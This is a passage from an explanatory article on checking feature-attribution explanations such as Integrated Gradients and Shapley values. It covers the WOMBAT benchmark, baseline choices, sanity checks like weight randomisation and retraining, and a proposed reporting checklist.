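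Another network, with a more conventional design, was built to detect fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. IG's score fell to 0.708, partly because the network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros. This is the same as IG's baseline, so IG gives oxygen no credit. The baseline is badly chosen, as in the blood-sugar example. Knowing the network's weights makes it possible to distinguish this fault from the effect of unrealistic inputs.

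### What known mechanisms leave open

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank attribution methods. WOMBAT proves that a failure can occur and helps explain why, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs in trained networks. A trained network may combine dozens of weak clues instead of detecting one motif, and nobody designed its response to half an atom. WOMBAT also excludes motifs with rings, which are common in drugs.

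Even the correct answer involves a choice. If a molecule contains the motif twice, WOMBAT's correct answer credits both copies, although either would be enough, so removing just one changes nothing. Mase and colleagues argue more generally that a contest to recover "true" attributions cannot settle which definition of importance is appropriate, because the methods define importance differently.

Sarpong and Commey credit Bastings and colleagues with a test on text classifiers that comes closer to ordinary models. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, and verify that the trained model uses it. They then check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. The rest of the model's reasoning remains unknown, so a method that finds a planted word may still miss subtler clues.

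### Checks on an explanation in use

None of these benchmarks can certify a particular explanation, but its user can run several checks.

A program can save every input on which the explanation method ran the model and count those that break known rules, such as a systolic pressure below the diastolic. For relations that aren't strict rules, it can check whether the inputs are farther from their nearest training records than new, real records are, though the result depends on how one scales the features. Large distances show that the explanation relies on extrapolation, but the extrapolation may still be good. IG can also mislead when the distances are small. Its path for the two thermometers never leaves the data, yet its attributions are (11, −10).

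One test is to compare the attributions with the model's outputs on real data. In baseline and marginal Shapley, an attribution is an average of differences between model outputs. If it is larger than the range of outputs on real data, at least one mixed input produced an output outside that range. The thermometer's 11 and the tax rate's 448 in the housing data are both signs of this. An attribution of ordinary size is much weaker evidence that the explanation is sound, because a wrong output can still look plausible.

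One test is to **change the baseline or the value function**. If a feature stays important under several sensible baselines, the conclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. But agreement between methods can be misleading when they share a weakness, as IG and baseline Shapley do. Disagreement is common and often harmless. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and they regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only if researchers hide their choice or present the result as the only correct one. A gap between marginal and conditional-expectation Shapley shows that the dependence between features matters, but it may arise because the conditional version credits features the model doesn't use, because the marginal version relies on unrealistic inputs, or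 because the conditional averages are poorly estimated.

One test is to retrain the model from several random starts, keep the versions whose predictions agree on held-out data and on the explicand, and compare their attributions. If the attributions differ widely, the data don't determine the explanation, so it isn't a sound basis for conclusions about the world. Each explanation may still describe its own model correctly, which is what an auditor would want. Similar attributions are reassuring but not conclusive, since models of the same type can share the same error, as the random forests in the permutation study did. Including models of different types or with different penalties helps.

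Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's weights with random ones and checking that the attributions change. If they don't, the method isn't explaining the network. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients among the methods that pass, so this check doesn't detect the problems with unrealistic inputs.

### What an explanation should disclose

A reader can't run any of these checks without knowing how somebody produced the explanation. The survey by Sarpong and Commey, from July 2026, proposes a ten-item reporting checklist based on five choices that an attribution method can involve:

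- the value function
- the reference, meaning one baseline or several
- the path from the reference to the explicand
- the distribution of altered inputs, for methods that sample around the explicand
- the conservation rule, for methods that pass a score backwards through the layers of a network

Sarpong and Commey also want researchers to use several different evaluation scores and to report where they disagree.

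A useful disclosure would add which unrealistic inputs the model received and what it output for them. For the 30-year-old with a blood pressure of 95/60, it could state that the method was baseline Shapley, that the baseline was a 70-year-old with 150/100, and that two of the eight inputs had a systolic pressure below the diastolic. It could also give the model's outputs on those two inputs next to the range of its outputs on real patients. The method has already computed the outputs on the mixed inputs, so the model doesn't need to be run on them again.
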